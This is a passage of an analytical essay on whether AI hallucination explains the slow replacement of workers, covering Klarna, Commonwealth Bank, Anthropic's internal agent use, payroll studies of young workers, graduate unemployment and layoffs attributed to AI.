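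Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was lower quality. That could include false answers, but it could also mean correct but unhelpful answers, or customers who couldn't get past the chatbot. Klarna kept its AI assistant and hired people to work alongside it, so it presumably found the assistant's errors tolerable.

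Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and in August it cancelled the cuts and apologised. The bank admitted it had not properly considered what the business needed. The finance workers' union said calls had been increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. By the union's account, the bank overestimated how much work the bot would take over, which is a different problem from hallucination.

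So poor service and bad planning are better supported explanations for the two best-known reversals than hallucination. However, companies have reasons not to publicize that their chatbots misinformed customers, and the Air Canada case shows that such errors happen. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* gives two other reasons for the slow progress: the technology is not yet good enough, and customers strongly prefer to deal with people. Eliminating hallucination would not change that preference.

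Reversals also attract more attention than successes. A company that quietly stops replacing the people who leave its call centre doesn't make the news, even if its chatbot works well for years.

### Software and hiring at Anthropic

Software has gone furthest in handing work to AI. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Claude still hallucinates, as its results on AA-Omniscience show.

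Even so, the company still employs programmers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical openings than they used to. The number of junior jobs can rise even as their share falls. For example, if a company went from hiring 100 technical staff a year, 40 of them junior, to hiring 200, 60 of them junior, the junior share would fall from 40% to 30% while the number of junior hires rose by half.

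The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Programmers produced more code, sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Higher output per person would suggest substitution in a firm with a fixed amount of work, but in a fast-growing firm it may mean only that the same people do more. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, since a model can write many that nobody needed.

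People have time to check little of the agents' work, which matters more for the question of automation. By August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. If checking took twice as long as reading, it would fill the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow and by monitoring the process instead of each result.

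Some of that output is presumably used without anyone reading it, and Anthropic has kept expanding the arrangement. This comes close to being an exception that would refute the strong claim, but programs test much of the code before it runs, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, is more willing than most companies to tolerate its faults. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its own staff benefit greatly from Claude.

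### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI is replacing people elsewhere, the effect should show up in occupations whose tasks a language model can do. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The three Stanford economists follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

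| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | about +11% |

The first two rows show no sign of mass displacement, but the gap is large among the youngest workers. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$), which is the shortfall the study reports. About half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, since it would still be 9% if young people's employment in the more exposed ones had stayed level.

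The gap in young workers' employment was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily since. This is mostly because employers have hired fewer young people, not because they have dismissed them, and pay has barely changed. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Several details point towards AI as a cause. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Using data on what people ask Claude to do, the economists find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

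Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call their findings causal estimates, and they explain why. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, which might mean that something else is hurting graduates or that AI affects graduates' work most. The gap is also wider in the ADP records than in national surveys.

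The age pattern bears most directly on hallucination. Firms already pay someone to review what junior staff write. If a partner has to review a first draft anyway, the firm can get the draft from a model and keep the partner. Hallucination then annoys the reviewer but doesn't stop the firm from hiring one fewer junior. On this reading, the figures show models replacing some junior staff without automating the work, as Xu, Hou and colleagues' model of a firm that checks everything would predict. They don't support the idea that models can work without the partner's review.

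### Studies that find little or nothing

Other data are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, through August 2026. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year because many start looking for work at once. They therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

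The researchers found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates, or with people of the same age who had no degree. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started, which adds almost two percentage points to the rate.

This conflicts with the Stanford result less than it seems to. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now manages a shop has left an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. That appears as a lost job in the payroll study but doesn't raise the unemployment rate. The household survey also contains far fewer young graduates than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's findings do make it unlikely that graduates' prospects of finding any work had collapsed by the summer of 2026.

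Studies of whole industries also disagree. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who associate AI with rising employment across sectors, and Tucker, who finds that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared, though some of Tucker's trends may have started earlier. According to The Straits Times, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and American employment or unemployment in June 2026, and a review by the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

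The largest number in recent headlines rests on the weakest comparison, which is between actual jobs and a projection of past growth. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the job market, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs that the trend implies.

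A pre-pandemic trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced much higher interest rates, as the report's own researchers acknowledge. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when models could do very little office work unaided, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of vacancies was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed across the whole economy.

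### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Employers often say AI is the reason for their job cuts. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. For scale, American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

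A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, has a reason to blame layoffs on AI, because investors may reward a company for adopting new technology and punish it for poor management. Marcus suspects this of the payments company Block, whose share price had collapsed before it announced mass layoffs. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has his own reasons to deny that they destroy jobs.

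Even a company that honestly attributes layoffs to AI may be dismissing people because it expects AI to do their work next year, and it may then learn, as Commonwealth Bank did, that it still needs them. AI has replaced workers only if the work keeps getting done with fewer people, and an announcement on the day of the layoffs is too early to show that.

The same count may also miss much of AI's effect on jobs. CAIS says it includes only companies that named AI in regulatory filings, and a company worried about its reputation can leave AI out. If the Stanford economists are right that firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer people, most of the effect won't appear in layoff announcements.

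### Slow organisations

AI has replaced relatively few workers so far, although models can already do many office tasks. One explanation is that models hallucinate and employers are waiting for fewer errors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people and organisations change slowly and would do so whatever the models could do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that institutions set. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

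Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If they are right about the cars, a machine can make fewer serious mistakes than people and still not replace them.

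Some evidence favours their explanation over the one based on hallucination. Anthropic has rebuilt its work around Claude, and its customers can buy much the same models, which have the same tendency to hallucinate. If errors were the main obstacle, those customers should have got about as far as Anthropic. They seem not to have, which suggests that how a firm organises work matters a great deal. But Anthropic also has other advantages, including early access to its own models, a workforce that knows their weaknesses, and a business built on code that a program can test.

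The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because much of the reorganising consists of dealing with errors. A law firm that wants agents to review contracts has to decide who checks what, automate checks on quotations, and settle who is liable for invented clauses. Regulators restrict machine-made legal advice partly because it can be wrong. If models stopped hallucinating, some of these changes would become unnecessary and others much easier, so a lower error rate should speed up adoption even if the main limit is how fast organisations change.

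Lack of ability is a third explanation, and it accounts for the disappointments of 2025 better than the other two. OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The agent had not hallucinated anything, and reorganising the office would not have helped. Agents have improved greatly since then, but Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

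If hallucination is holding employers back, AI should start replacing workers faster soon after models become markedly more accurate, beginning with work where errors do serious harm. If the limit is how quickly organisations change, replacement should continue gradually and go furthest in young firms that can design their work around AI from the start. So far the gap for young workers has widened steadily, and it appears in junior jobs where someone was already checking the work. This pattern fits the second explanation somewhat better, but the payroll records stop in June 2026, before most of the models that now lead the accuracy tests came out.
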